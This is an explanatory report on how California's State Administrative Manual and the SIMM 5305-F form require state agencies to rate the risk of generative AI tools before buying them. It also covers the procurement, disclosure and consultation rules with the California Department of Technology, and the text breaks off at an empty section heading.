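# California's generative AI risk assessment and State Administrative Manual rules for state agencies

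## What are these rules, where did they come from, and whom do they bind?

California requires its state agencies to rate the risk of generative AI tools before buying them. Generative AI (GenAI) is software, such as ChatGPT, that learns patterns from a large body of existing material and produces new text, images, audio, video or computer code. The California Department of Technology (CDT), which sets information technology policy for the state's executive branch, introduced the requirement in 2024 and expanded the rules in February 2025. An agency describes its intended use of a tool on a standard form and rates the risk as low, moderate or high. If the rating is moderate or high, CDT generally reviews the proposal with the agency before the agency awards a contract.

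### The manuals and the notices

The rules are in two manuals. The State Administrative Manual (SAM) contains the state's management rules for its agencies, on technology and much else, and its AI sections begin at 4986. The Statewide Information Management Manual (SIMM), published by the California Department of Technology (CDT), contains the forms, instructions and technical standards for carrying out SAM's technology policy. For example, SAM 4986.9 requires an agency to assess the risk of a GenAI tool before it awards a contract, and the assessment form is SIMM 5305-F. Because the form is separate from the policy, CDT can change it without changing the requirement to do an assessment. CDT has rewritten the form's questions and issued a shorter form for simple cases.

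The California Department of Technology (CDT) announces changes through two series of notices. A Technology Letter is an official communication about new or changed IT policies, procedures, services or standards, according to CDT's *Technology Letters* index. Procedures/Standards Updates, numbered with the prefix PS, give guidance on applying the policies.

The 2025 policy made part of the first GenAI letter, from March 2024, out of date, but the index still listed all three GenAI letters as active in June 2026. CDT wrote in the 2024 letter that low-risk purchases needed no consultation. Under the SAM text of February 2025, CDT may require consultation even for those purchases.

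### From executive order to manual

The rules began with Executive Order N-12-23, a directive to state agencies that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 6, 2023. According to the California Department of Technology's *Executive Orders Related to IT*, the order called for a report on the uses and risks of GenAI in state government, and for risk analysis, procurement guidelines, workforce training and "sandboxes" (closed environments for testing).

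The California Department of Technology (CDT) issued its first policy response, *Technology Letter 24-01* (2024), on March 21, 2024. CDT added definitions of AI and GenAI to the State Administrative Manual (SAM), opened section 4986 with a short introduction, and told agencies to keep an inventory of their GenAI. It also required every solicitation, for technology or anything else, to include language obliging vendors to identify any GenAI in what they offered. Agencies had until April 30 to add that language to all solicitations.

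The risk form, SIMM 5305-F, took effect more slowly. Until July 1, 2024, an agency's chief information officer or a designee had to consult CDT about every GenAI purchase. From that date, the agency filled in the form instead and had to consult CDT only if the purchase was rated moderate or high risk. The form was partly a way to relieve CDT of looking at every purchase so it could concentrate on the riskier ones.

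The form's revision histories give conflicting dates for its first appearance, January and March 2024. The California Department of Technology's *SIMM Revision Summary January 2024* (2024) lists changes to three other documents (the two parts of the IT compliance certification and the guidelines for statements of work) but has no entry for 5305-F. CDT announced those three changes, along with the form, in the March letter. March therefore seems more likely as the date the form became public, even if CDT drafted it in January.

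State guidelines issued in 2024 distinguished intentional purchases, where an agency sets out to buy a GenAI tool, from incidental ones, where GenAI is part of something the agency was buying anyway, such as office software with a built-in writing assistant. CDT put the disclosure language into every solicitation because an agency renewing its document software, for example, may not know it is buying GenAI unless the vendor has to say so. Under CDT's 2025 wording, a contractor must also give notice when it plans to use GenAI to produce its own work for the state, if that use materially affects a state system, the risk to the state or performance of the contract.

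On July 1, 2024, the day the form became mandatory, CDT issued an update, Technology Letter 24-03. The changes appear to have been administrative. Industry Insider's *CDT Issues New Technology Letter on GenAI Updates* describes minor edits to the compliance certification, new language in the state's GenAI toolkit for buyers, and a new name for a standard form.

### What the 2024 statutes added

Later in 2024 the Legislature passed three bills that the California Department of Technology (CDT) then worked into the State Administrative Manual. CDT's *Technology Letter 25-01* (2025) credits each bill with a different contribution.

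SB 896, the GenAI Accountability Act, covers state government's own use of GenAI. It addresses transparency, risk assessment, and clear communication when an agency uses AI in a public service. Its clearest effect on SAM is in section 4986.10, which requires agencies to tell people when GenAI has produced a communication and how to reach a human employee. AB 2013 requires public disclosure of the data used to train GenAI models, including summaries of the datasets and their sources. SAM section 4986.4 applies that duty to tools that state bodies develop themselves and offer to Californians. AB 2885 set uniform definitions of AI for California law, and CDT revised the SAM glossary, section 4819.2, to match.

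AB 2885 defines artificial intelligence as an engineered or machine-based system, with some degree of autonomy, that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. GenAI is a narrower class, which SB 896 and AB 2013 define, in nearly the same words, as AI that can generate synthetic content, such as text, images, video and audio, that emulates the structure and characteristics of its training data.

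The introduction at SAM 4986 discusses AI in general, including machine learning and automated decision-making, but the thirteen sections that follow it deal only with GenAI. A model that scores benefit claims for likely fraud and generates no content therefore falls outside those sections. It may still fall under a separate state law on high-risk automated decision systems, which covers systems that assist or replace human decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects.

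### The 2025 policy and later changes

CDT issued sections 4986.1 to 4986.13 with Technology Letter 25-01 on February 20, 2025. The letter also introduced a new project management process for GenAI projects (SIMM 19H) and a revised 5305-F with new parts on safeguards and data types, and it retired a separate GenAI reporting form, STD 1000. The Department of General Services, which oversees state purchasing, updated its own guidance the same day. Its bulletin, *Updated Procurement Guidance Applicable to ALL Purchases (IT & Non-IT)* (2025), applies to more than technology purchases, since a contract for consulting or printing can involve GenAI as easily as a contract for software.

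Since then CDT has mostly changed the forms. It revised 5305-F again in August 2025, but neither series of notices lists that revision, so an official who followed only the notices would have missed it. On October 3, 2025, CDT's *PS032* introduced SIMM 150, a partly filled-in short form for low-risk office productivity tools. In February 2026, CDT edited the policy itself, in section 4986.12 on acceptable use.

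The California Department of Technology (CDT) issued the next notice, PS-033, *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process*, on June 30, 2026. Through it, CDT set up pre-negotiated contracts that state and local bodies can use to buy GenAI office tools. The notice cites a different executive order as its basis, N-30-25 of July 2025, which concerns government efficiency and faster procurement. The early notices focused on careful monitoring, but by 2026 CDT was also trying to speed up low-risk purchases. PS-033 was still the newest entry on CDT's list of procedures notices in late July 2026.

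Newsom also signed AI orders in 2026 that could affect the manuals, though less directly than N-12-23 did. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), dated March 30, gave CDT and the Department of General Services 120 days, or until July 28, to recommend new certifications for state contracting, which vendors would use to attest to and explain their safeguards. According to Industry Insider, the order also calls for guidance on watermarking AI-generated images and video and a toolkit to help departments collect less sensitive data, among other tasks. None of these tasks amends SAM or SIMM, but the certifications could well lead to an amendment if the state adopts them.

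In *Executive Order N-9-26* (September 18, 2026), Newsom directed the Government Operations Agency to set criteria for independent organizations that will check AI models for safety, and to recommend changes to the laws on companies developing the most advanced models. The order does not instruct CDT to do anything or change either manual.

### Two classes of state body

The thirteen sections vary in which bodies they bind. California's State Administrative Manual distinguishes two classes. An Executive Branch State Entity is a department, agency, board or commission under the Governor's direct authority. State Entity is a wider term that covers all of those as well as bodies outside the Governor's control, including colleges and universities, independently established entities, and offices under constitutional officers such as the Attorney General or the State Controller, whom voters elect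 separately.

The State Administrative Manual's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Policy Introduction* (2025) applies the policy by default to all State Entities and to the employees, contractors and authorized users who work with GenAI within the state. Seven of the later sections narrow that scope. The table is current as of February 2025.

| SAM section | What it governs | Whom it binds |
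|---|---|---|
| 4986.1 | Purpose and default scope of the policy | All State Entities |
| 4986.2 | Definitions | All State Entities, by default |
| 4986.3 | Identifying GenAI uses; inventory of high-risk uses | Executive Branch only |
| 4986.4 | Publishing information about training data | All State Entities |
| 4986.5 | Hosting and cloud services | Executive Branch only |
| 4986.6 | Trials: proofs of concept and minimum viable products | Executive Branch only |
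| 4986.7 | Planning and approval of IT projects using GenAI | Executive Branch only |
| 4986.8 | Management of those projects | Executive Branch only |
| 4986.9 | Procurement, including the risk assessment | All State Entities, unless statute or policy exempts them |
| 4986.10 | Privacy, and telling the public about GenAI | All State Entities |
| 4986.11 | Security and incident reporting | All State Entities |
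| 4986.12 | Acceptable use by staff | Executive Branch only |
| 4986.13 | Workforce training | Executive Branch only |

The division partly follows the legal sources. Sections 4986.3 and 4986.6 are based on the Governor's order and apply only to the Governor's own departments, while the sections on training data, procurement and public disclosure cite statutes and apply to all State Entities. However, Sections 4986.12 and 4986.13 also cite statutes but apply only to the executive branch, and the security section applies to all State Entities without citing a statute in its references.

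The State Controller's Office, for example, is a State Entity but not an Executive Branch State Entity, because the Controller is an elected constitutional officer. If the office wanted to buy a chatbot to answer questions about unclaimed property, a program it runs, under 4986.9 it would have to complete the risk assessment before awarding the contract, send the form to CDT, and consult CDT if the rating was moderate or high. Under 4986.10 it would have to tell people that GenAI is producing the answers and give them a way to reach a person. A data leak through the chatbot would trigger the reporting duties in 4986.11. If the office developed the chatbot itself, it would also have to publish a summary of the training data under 4986.4.

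The Controller's Office need not test the chatbot in a CDT-approved sandbox, host it in a CDT-approved data center, run the project under SIMM 19H or list it in the high-risk inventory that 4986.3 requires. The Department of Motor Vehicles, which is under the Governor, would have to follow all of those rules for an identical product. However, the exemptions are narrower than the table suggests. The Controller's purchasing staff still need GenAI procurement training, because that requirement is in 4986.9 rather than the training section, and 4986.11 requires every State Entity to document its GenAI systems in its security plans.

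PS-033 makes it less clear whether the Controller's Office must complete a risk assessment. For purchases through the new shared contracts, CDT requires one from Executive Branch State Entities, while other state bodies are only "encouraged" to carry out their own. This is hard to reconcile with section 4986.9, which requires the assessment from all State Entities. The difference may be explained by that section's exemptions, which can be granted by policy and also cover any use that CDT has determined to be low risk, the kind of use the shared contracts serve. But CDT did not invoke either exemption in the notice, and it reminded buyers there that SAM still applies. Until CDT settles the point, it would be safer for the Controller's Office to complete the form.

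## How does the form decide whether a use is low, moderate or high risk?

An agency rates a GenAI use on three things: the harm a security failure could cause, the kind of data the tool handles, and the job the agency wants the tool to do. The highest of the three ratings becomes the overall rating. The agency does this on SIMM 5305-F, the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025). The August 2025 edition appears to be current, since the department's *SIMM 5300* index still gave that date for the form in June 2026.

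Part 1 of the form determines the risk rating. An agency goes on to Part 2, which contains mandatory safeguards and further questions, only if the rating is moderate or high.

### Which tools need a rating

An agency must fill in the form for every GenAI purchase, acquisition and renewal, and for any GenAI system it develops itself. It must also assess tools it acquired before the form came out, and keep those assessments in case CDT wants them for a security audit.

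An agency also needs to assess free tools that handle state data. For example, it needs an assessment if an employee pastes a draft state contract into a free chatbot or installs a browser extension that reads state documents. It does not need one if an employee reads the AI-written answer at the top of search results or asks a chatbot a general question without entering state data.

### What the agency enters in Part 1

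The agency first ticks the types of data at risk on three lists, which can overlap. The personal information list has 27 boxes, covering sensitive data such as Social Security numbers and fingerprints but also ordinary details such as a name, a telephone number or a statement attributed to an individual. The confidential list has 16 boxes, including legal advice, trade secrets, health records, federal tax information and network security logs. The public list has six, including one for aggregated data such as census or traffic figures. Data that needs unusually high accuracy has a box on both the confidential and public lists, so a need for accuracy does not by itself make data confidential.

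The agency then lists the tool's vendor, product, model, version and license tier, and states whether the tool runs in the cloud or on the agency's own machines. It describes the current work process from start to finish and explains which steps GenAI will replace, improve or add. It also lists any GenAI features it will switch off, such as incidental ones that come with a renewal.

The next part of the form covers the planned safeguards. CDT lists sample safeguards at the back of the form for thirteen general risks and for particular kinds of tool. For example, it suggests preventing leaks by masking sensitive details before they reach the tool, and having coding assistants generate code in small batches that staff can read and understand. Agencies must adapt these samples to their own product, but they inherit CDT's safeguards when they use a service that CDT manages.

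Finally, the agency's information security officer rates the use under FIPS 199, a federal standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) titled *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*. The officer gives separate ratings for three kinds of failure: loss of confidentiality (unauthorized disclosure of information), loss of integrity (unauthorized modification or destruction of information) and loss of availability (disrupted access to the information or the system). Each rating is low if NIST would class the likely harm as limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. The officer must consider prompts, outputs, source data and training data.

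FIPS 199 is a security standard, so it fits some GenAI problems poorly. If a chatbot gives a resident the wrong deadline because of a model error, nobody has modified information without authorization. Such errors affect the rating mainly through CDT's criteria on how an agency uses the output.

### The rule and the three tiers

With the levels ordered from low to high, the rule has two steps:

- FIPS 199 level = the highest of confidentiality, integrity and availability
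- Overall rating = the highest of FIPS 199 level, data type and use case

In CDT's example on the form, a system has a low FIPS 199 level, a mission-related use (moderate) and confidential data (high), so its overall rating is high. An agency cannot average the inputs or offset a high one with a low one.

The table below condenses CDT's criteria.

| Rating | Harm from a security failure | Criteria for data and use | Examples CDT gives |
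|---|---|---|---|
| High | Severe or catastrophic | The use involves personal or confidential data, or supports decisions that affect public safety | Biometric, medical, financial, procurement or investigative data; network diagrams; water treatment ratios; load limits for bridges |
| Moderate | Serious | No personal or confidential data, but the output leads to decisions in public programs, or supports other decisions without expert verification. Also any mission-critical, critical infrastructure or public-facing system | Coding assistants; chatbots for staff or the public; customer service; legal or tax recommendations; eligibility assessments for housing or income assistance |
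| Low | Limited | No personal or confidential data, and either no part in decisions or verification by a qualified expert | Spam filters; malware and intrusion detection; grammar, summary and translation tools; images and advertising |

CDT put most of the criteria about decisions and public-facing systems in a column headed "Data Type", which is confusing because they describe uses. The placement doesn't change the risk level, because the highest entry in any column determines it.

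The rule also makes the FIPS 199 ratings less important than their space on the form suggests. Any personal data makes the overall rating high, even if the harm would be mild. A leak of a few office telephone numbers, for example, might do only limited harm, and an officer could reasonably rate its confidentiality impact as low, but the overall rating would still be high. The FIPS 199 level can change the outcome only when the other two inputs are below high, such as when a tool uses only public data but an outage would stop an essential service.

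### Worked examples

Suppose a department uses a GenAI tool to summarize published reports on remote work, and its managers rely on the summaries to decide how to arrange office space. A second department runs a chatbot that answers general questions about a benefits program, and later lets applicants enter their names and incomes to get answers about their own cases. The FIPS 199 levels in these examples are assumptions, since each department's security officer would have to set them.

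| Use | FIPS 199 level | Data type | Use case | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, with an expert checking each one against the reports | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| The same summaries, unchecked | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Benefits chatbot with general answers only | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| The same chatbot with applicants' details | Moderate | High | Moderate | High |

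The first two rows have different ratings because of the expert's check. The check matters only because the managers base a decision on the summaries. If they read them only for background, the use would be low risk even without a check. If the summaries led to decisions about what a public program offers, that alone would make the use moderate risk, even with a check, because CDT included no exception for verified output.

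CDT is less clear about what the expert has to verify. The moderate criterion covers uses where no expert has checked the model or its output against the original source. Under the low criterion, the expert verifies the "original data source" of the output. If an expert approved the reports but never read the summaries, the use might seem to meet the low criterion, but it would also meet the moderate one, and the higher rating would apply. The safer reading is that someone qualified has to compare the summaries with the reports.

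The low rating depends on this promise, which the agency makes before it starts using the tool. With a low rating, the agency skips Part 2, where it would have to explain how it will catch errors, but CDT reserves the right to audit low ratings.

Most other safeguards have no effect on the rating. At the end of Part 1, the agency records a separate "safeguard level" ("not identified", "partially identified", "mostly identified", "fully identified" or "not applicable"), but the formula does not use it. Two agencies with the same chatbot and the same data would get the same rating even if one had documented every safeguard and the other had considered none. A safeguard can lower the rating only by changing one of the three inputs, as expert verification does. Removing all personal details before the data reaches the tool would presumably also do this.

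The benefits chatbot might move from moderate to high risk without anyone intending it, because people with questions about benefits are likely to type in details of their own circumstances even if the chatbot does not ask for them. For staff chatbots, CDT warns that employees may enter personal information to get tailored answers and that the system may log it, and it suggests a clear usage policy and a pop-up notice. Its samples for public-facing tools do not include this warning, although its general list covers accidental exposure through data input. A careful department would therefore rate the chatbot on what people will probably type, and choose high unless it can filter those details out.

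### Where the criteria and the examples conflict

A GenAI intrusion detector that reads a department's logs should be high risk under the highest-wins rule, even though CDT lists intrusion detection, packet inspection and system monitoring as low-risk uses. These tools read network traffic and logs, and the form lists "security & transaction logs" as confidential data. The high-risk examples also include ports, protocols and network diagrams.

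The conflict probably arose because CDT added the detailed list of data types in February 2025, after the 2024 edition had already included malware detection and network analysis as low-risk examples. CDT's *GenAI Risk Assessment for General Office Productivity* (2025), the short form for office tools, may have a similar problem because it mentions network analysis alongside translation.

Eligibility assessments for housing or income assistance, which CDT lists as moderate risk, are a more serious case because they affect who gets help. But an agency can hardly assess whether someone qualifies without knowing their income and household circumstances, and usually their name, so nearly every real assessment would be high risk. The moderate rating would fit an anonymous calculator that gives a rough indication of eligibility and keeps no record of who used it.

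The form can also give a rating that seems too high when public documents contain personal information. The list of personal information includes names and attributed statements, and the form makes no exception for information that is already public. On a literal reading, the summaries of remote work reports would be high risk if the reports named their authors. CDT can hardly have intended this, since it lists tools that find case law as low risk, and court judgments are full of names and statements. But an agency that wanted to summarize public comments on a proposed rule would have to guess whether that use was high risk.

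General-purpose assistants are also hard to rate because the same product can summarize documents (low risk), write code (moderate) and answer staff questions as a chatbot (moderate). The rating depends on which uses the agency describes. If the agency enables features it didn't describe, it has to submit a new form.

If an example and a criterion point to different ratings, the rule favors the higher one. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether agencies follow this rule, because CDT treats completed forms as confidential.

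### What Part 2 adds

If a use is rated moderate or high, the agency marks each of 20 mandatory minimum safeguards yes, no or not applicable. CDT requires agencies to meet all of them and discusses them during consultation. The safeguards fall into roughly four groups, although CDT does not group them on the form.

Four of the conditions concern public services. A person has to verify the output, the system must not reduce the availability of state services, it must not have the potential to degrade them, and the agency must be able to provide the same service if the tool fails. The "potential to degrade" condition is hard to take literally, because almost any public chatbot could occasionally make a service worse.

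Seven concern security. The agency must manage user accounts through a state-owned system, keep data from being exposed to the internet, follow the state's security settings, encrypt sensitive data and require more than one proof of identity for remote access. Cloud systems must keep all data in the United States and block remote access from abroad. The agency also needs a "zero-trust" design, in which the system verifies every user and device instead of trusting those already inside the network. CDT has cited NIST publication 800-27 for this since 2024, but NIST's guide to zero trust is 800-207, so the number is probably a typo.

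Another five cover control of data. Agencies that share a system need a data-sharing agreement, nobody may sell the data to data brokers, and the agency must opt out of having its data used to train commercial models. Unless the contract provides otherwise, prompts and their output count as work product, which the contractor may use only to perform the contract. The state keeps "Government Purpose Rights" in that material.

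The last four restrict what the system produces or does. It must not infringe copyright, impersonate people or commit fraud, or improperly track individuals on a large scale, and it must be designed to avoid illicit content. Published statements of fact need credible sources, and generated images and videos must credit the GenAI tool even if they have been heavily edited.

The agency then answers 12 questions in writing, four on each of three subjects:

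- On transparency, how will people learn that they are dealing with GenAI, how will the agency label the output, how can someone audit the system, and how can a person correct or appeal an error?
- On human oversight, how will staff find and fix false output, who will use the system and which communities might it affect, how will the agency check that the risk level has not changed, and can it export the logs to security monitoring software?
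- On equity, will the system make decisions about housing, education, employment, credit, health care or criminal justice, will those decisions take account of diversity, equity, inclusion or accessibility, will the system affect minors, and will its decisions affect public safety?

CDT assigns no points to the answers, and they do not change the rating from Part 1. An agency with a low-risk tool never reaches the equity questions. For example, a tool that drafts job advertisements could well be low risk because it creates content and needs no personal data, but it could write advertisements that put off older applicants.

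Part 2 is identical for moderate and high ratings, so choosing between them doesn't change the form's questions or safeguards. The choice does affect later reporting, because California's State Administrative Manual bases the inventory of high-risk GenAI uses on the form's rating. This test differs from the statutory one for high-risk automated decision systems.

### What changed from the 2024 form

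The June 2024 edition of the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* used a simpler method. An agency compared the type of information and its expected use, then chose a risk level from a table of criteria and examples. The form had no FIPS 199 rating to fill in and no explicit rule that the highest input determines the risk level. It covered only new purchases and acquisitions.

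Under the 2024 table, decisions about public services made without personal data met the criteria for both high and moderate risk. In February 2025, CDT classified them as moderate. It also removed "decision making that impact financial or benefit claims" from the high-risk examples and added eligibility assessments to the moderate ones. These changes make little difference to any system that handles applicants' personal data, although they appear to relax the rules.

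A missing privacy assessment no longer directly affects the rating. In 2024, an agency that had not completed one automatically received a high rating and had to consult CDT. Now the agency must have a completed assessment available on request. CDT also dropped a question about what alternatives to GenAI the agency had considered. That question was useful because it made the agency explain why it needed GenAI.

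The minimum safeguards also changed. CDT no longer requires the state to own all generated output. Contract terms on work product and government rights have replaced that requirement. CDT also dropped a requirement that the system not affect physical equipment in ways that might endanger public health and safety.

The California Department of Technology's revision history for August 2025 lists only one change, a step in which the agency's labor relations officer reviews the form. But the department also reworded the criteria on expert verification and removed data on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility from the high-risk examples, where it had appeared in February.

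### What the form takes from NIST's AI framework

According to the State of California's *Do risk assessment and prepare procurement package*, CDT based the form on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the state's two manuals. The framework is a voluntary 2023 guide that divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Parts of the form correspond fairly well to three of these. The agency maps the use when it describes its work process and data, manages the risks when it chooses safeguards, and takes on some governance duties when it signs the form and updates its usage policy. The questions on transparency, oversight and equity also reflect NIST's concerns with accountability and harmful bias.

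The form is weakest on measurement, because CDT asks how the agency will test the system and detect false output but does not require an error rate, a bias test or any other result before the agency chooses a rating. The three-level scale comes from FIPS 199, a security standard that NIST wrote long before generative AI was in common use.

NIST's AI framework treats risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. CDT's rating has no separate input for likelihood, so a tool that exposes personal data once a decade gets the same rating as one that does so every week. The State of California's *Evaluating use cases* advises agencies to consider the scale and duration of possible harm as well as its severity, but the rating has no separate inputs for scale or duration either. A chatbot that handles personal data is high risk whether it does so for 200 people or two million.

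## What must an agency do before it buys, builds or uses a tool?

Before it awards a contract, an agency must find out whether the purchase includes GenAI, assess the risk and the effect on privacy, and consult CDT if the risk rating requires it. Most of these rules are in SAM 4986.9 and apply to all State Entities. Departments under the Governor must also follow rules on testing, hosting, training and everyday use by staff.

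### Finding out whether a purchase includes GenAI

The California Department of General Services' *Chapter 2300* (2025), the GenAI chapter of the State Contracting Manual, requires purchasing staff who know from the start that a purchase involves GenAI to get confirmation from their own department's chief information officer before they proceed. An email is enough, as long as they keep it on file.

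Otherwise the state depends on vendors to disclose GenAI. The State Administrative Manual (SAM) requires a disclosure clause in solicitations and contracts for IT and telecommunications. The contracting manual extends the clause to all written solicitations, and buyers may not change its wording. A bidder must disclose in writing any GenAI it will deliver, and any use of GenAI in its own work that has a "material impact". SAM defines a material impact as an effect substantial enough to reasonably influence a decision, with a separate test for each of three cases.

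| What the GenAI work affects | When the impact is material | Examples in SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality of a state system | The work could substantially affect the system's data or security, and doing it badly could cause major disruption | Writing source code; acceptance testing |
| Risk to the state | The work could substantially affect the state's operations, finances, security or reputation, and doing it badly would make damage likely or severe | Examining non-public data; helping to make decisions on public health, safety or welfare |
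| Contract performance | Failure to do the work as agreed would be a material breach of contract | Drafting reports or other deliverables without human review |

The contract performance test is based on how serious a failure would be, but its example depends on whether a person reviewed the work. A consultant whose staff check every page of a GenAI-drafted report could therefore conclude either that its use is material or that it isn't. The vendor is the first to judge whether its own use is material, and the agency may have no other way of finding out about it.

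A bidder that hides its use of GenAI may be disqualified. If a bidder discloses GenAI, the state may still reject the bid as too risky or add special terms to the contract. In 2024, officials told vendors that the state would not use the disclosure form then in effect to disqualify them, Industry Insider reported. After the award, contract managers must watch for GenAI that the vendor didn't disclose and report any they find to the chief information officer.

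### The assessments and the exemptions

The agency must complete the risk assessment before it awards the contract. The State of California's guidance *Evaluation and selection* puts this step earlier, while the agency is still comparing bids. This makes sense because two bidders may offer tools that handle data differently.

The agency also completes a privacy assessment (SIMM 5310-C), which CDT can ask to see, and certifies that the purchase complies with state IT policies (SIMM 71B). It needs a governance team from several disciplines to monitor the tool's security, privacy and operational risks for as long as it is in use.

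SAM 4986.9 exempts nine kinds of purchase from the risk assessment:

- goods and services that agencies must buy from the California Prison Industry Authority
- mandatory services from the Office of State Publishing
- mandatory services from CDT
- surplus property from the Department of General Services
- leases and other real estate transactions
- agreements between state departments that involve no outside contractor
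- commodities with no technology or service component, such as staplers, mops and hammers
- cloud software licenses or subscriptions for online content, such as news and training
- any other GenAI use that CDT determines to be low risk

SAM calls all of these "low-risk GenAI uses", even purchases such as mops that involve no GenAI. They are exempt only from the risk assessment, so the disclosure clause still applies. In February 2025, the California Department of General Services (2025) deleted a broader list of purchases that had been exempt from the GenAI purchasing procedures and gave agencies until March 20 to comply fully with the new rules.

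A hurried reader could have taken the exemption for cloud licenses to cover cloud software in general. The California Department of General Services' *November 2025 Revision Summary* (2025) records a minor update to clarify the exemption.

According to the California Department of Technology (CDT)'s *Options for Acquiring GenAI Productivity Tools* (2025), agencies also need no 5305-F for anything in its Private Cloud Marketplace, an online store of pre-approved services, because CDT chose the offerings for their compliance with state policy. This waiver probably relies on the last exemption, although CDT does not cite it. But the form rates a use as well as a product, so a department could buy a pre-approved assistant and then use it on applicants' medical records, a high-risk use, without having filled in the form.

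### What each rating requires before award

With a low rating, the agency can usually go ahead with the purchase. With a moderate or high rating, SAM requires it to consult CDT and examine the vendor more closely. The agency must check the vendor's security and privacy practices against state policy and two NIST publications, the AI Risk Management Framework and a catalog of security controls called 800-53. The vendor must report incidents, keep logs and cooperate if the system fails. It must also document how it developed and trained the system, including the origin of its datasets and any pre-trained models, which could be difficult for a company that builds its product on another firm's model.

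Moderate and high ratings can also lead to GenAI Special Provisions, extra contract terms that the department's chief information officer selects case by case in consultation with CDT. If the GenAI's scope later changes in ways the consultation did not cover, the agency must go back to CDT, according to the State of California's *Procurement process for GenAI*.

### How the duty to send forms to CDT changed

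CDT has changed its mind about how much it wants to see, mainly for low-risk purchases.

| From | Low risk | Moderate risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Complete the form; no consultation | Consult CDT before award | Consult CDT before award |
| February 2025 | Submit the form; consult if CDT requires it | Submit the form and consult | Submit the form and consult |
| October 2025 | As before, with a short form for office tools | No change | No change |
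| June 2026, for executive branch purchases through the new shared contracts | Keep the form and do not submit it | Submit the form; consult if CDT asks | Submit the form and consult |

The short form, SIMM 150, reduced the paperwork, but agencies still had to submit it. Under the California Department of Technology's *New SIMM 150 GenAI Risk Assessment EZ Forms* (2025), an agency could proceed with a purchase as soon as it submitted the form.

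SIMM 150 covers twelve categories of office work, including summarizing, translation, spreadsheet formulas and meeting notes. An agency fills in one form per product and ticks the uses that apply. Each use comes with suggested safeguards. The California Department of Technology allows the form only for public information and low-risk uses, and excludes automated decision systems and anything that materially affects people's health, safety or welfare. If a tool searches the internet in real time, the agency must restrict it to the state's ca.gov sites.

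Some of the listed uses are hard to fit within those limits. Scheduling meetings from staff calendars normally involves names, which count as personal information. A tool confined to ca.gov sites would not help much in finding academic sources, another listed use. Chatbots are a bigger problem because SIMM 150 includes them as office tools that can explain policies and give basic troubleshooting advice, but the rating table in the same form puts internal chatbots for "process advice" at moderate risk. An agency could reasonably use the short form for a chatbot that would require consultation with CDT under the table.

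An accurate risk rating has mattered more since June 2026, when the California Department of Technology (CDT) issued PS-033. An executive branch agency that buys through the new shared contracts now keeps its low-risk forms for future audits, and CDT tells it not to submit them. If the agency rates a chatbot's risk too low, CDT will not see the form unless it asks for it.

PS-033 also conflicts with SAM 4986.9, which tells agencies to submit forms for all risk levels and to seek consultation on both moderate and high-risk uses. SAM allows CDT to exempt uses it determines are low risk, which might justify PS-033's rule on low-risk forms, but SAM has no similar exception for moderate uses. The November 2025 update to 4986.9 dealt only with the cloud license exemption. In September 2026, the state's online purchasing guidance still described consultation as mandatory for both moderate and high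 ratings, but it also mentioned a vendor form that CDT retired in February 2025, so it may be out of date.

For moderate uses the practical difference may be small, because the agency still has to submit the form and wait for CDT's recommendations. An agency that wants to be sure it complies with SAM could ask for a consultation even if CDT doesn't request one.

### Who decides

The agency rates the risk of its own intended use on the 5305-F, which CDT has called a "Self Risk Assessment". The agency's chief information officer completes the first part of the form, and its information security officer supplies the security ratings. Both must sign the short form. By signing, they certify the intended use and its risk level, and commit the agency to the state's security and privacy policies.

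CDT's role is to consult, make recommendations and audit. SAM 4986.9 requires the agency to consult CDT but does not say that CDT must approve the purchase. When the state published its first guidelines in March 2024, each agency decided whether to buy, according to StateScoop's *‘Tools, not rules’*. Jeffery Marino, then director of the state data office, told the outlet that departments were responsible for any risk or unintended consequences, and that this was why the guidelines called for a team in every department. CDT has since turned much of that guidance into binding policy, but departments still assign the rating.

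There is a good case for this arrangement, because a department knows its own data and work processes better than CDT does, and CDT would waste time reviewing every grammar checker. CDT also wants agencies to adopt these tools faster. In 2025 it said office tools could save workers time and that it was trying to remove bottlenecks in buying them. CDT's *New Statewide IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contracts* (2026) cites shorter purchasing times and lower costs as the reasons for the shared contracts.

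The officials who rate a tool may also want to buy it, which gives them a reason to rate its risk low. A low rating lets them skip the second part of the form, the mandatory consultation and the special contract terms, as well as CDT's review on the shared contracts. The criteria are unclear enough that a busy office could choose the easier interpretation in good faith.

CDT's right to audit low ratings is the main check. CDT can find out who is using the shared contracts because state buyers must send it an order form for each purchase. It could compare those orders with the risk assessments that agencies keep. But CDT can't tell much from an order for an office assistant about what staff will do with it, so the audits would have to look at actual use.

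### The labor relations check

In August 2025, CDT added a labor relations step to the risk form. The chief information officer ticks a box acknowledging that the department's labor relations officer has received and reviewed a copy of the form. The labor relations officer works for management and does not have to sign or approve anything. The form does not require the department to notify a union, but it includes a reminder that departments are responsible for following labor rules when a change affects employees' terms and conditions of employment.

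CDT had already told managers in July 2025 to work with labor relations staff so that any required union notice or bargaining took place before they introduced a GenAI tool. The same month, the California Government Operations Agency's *Supporting a GenAI ready State Workforce* (2025) gave departments criteria for evaluating their GenAI efforts, with an emphasis on communication, training and managing change.

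Unions have responded to AI at work in general rather than to this checkbox. SEIU Local 1000, the largest union of state workers, said in its *Statement on New AI Executive Order* (2026) that its members were already concerned about AI tools that created more work and produced inaccuracies. The union was commenting on a May 2026 order about workers who lose their jobs to AI.

The Peace Officers Research Association of California, a police group, sponsored AB 2656, a bill that went much further than the checkbox. It proposed requiring public employers to give unions 45 days' written notice before developing, buying or using GenAI for tasks within union members' scope of work, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Local government groups opposed the bill as an unnecessary burden.

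Opponents could also point to existing law. Bloomberg Government's *New California AI Bills Put Labor Union Notice Duties in Focus* says public employers arguably already have to notify unions and negotiate when they propose to change terms of employment. Even so, a fixed notice period would settle when a department must tell unions about a tool. Under the current form, a department can tick the box the day before it awards the contract.

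### Building and testing a tool

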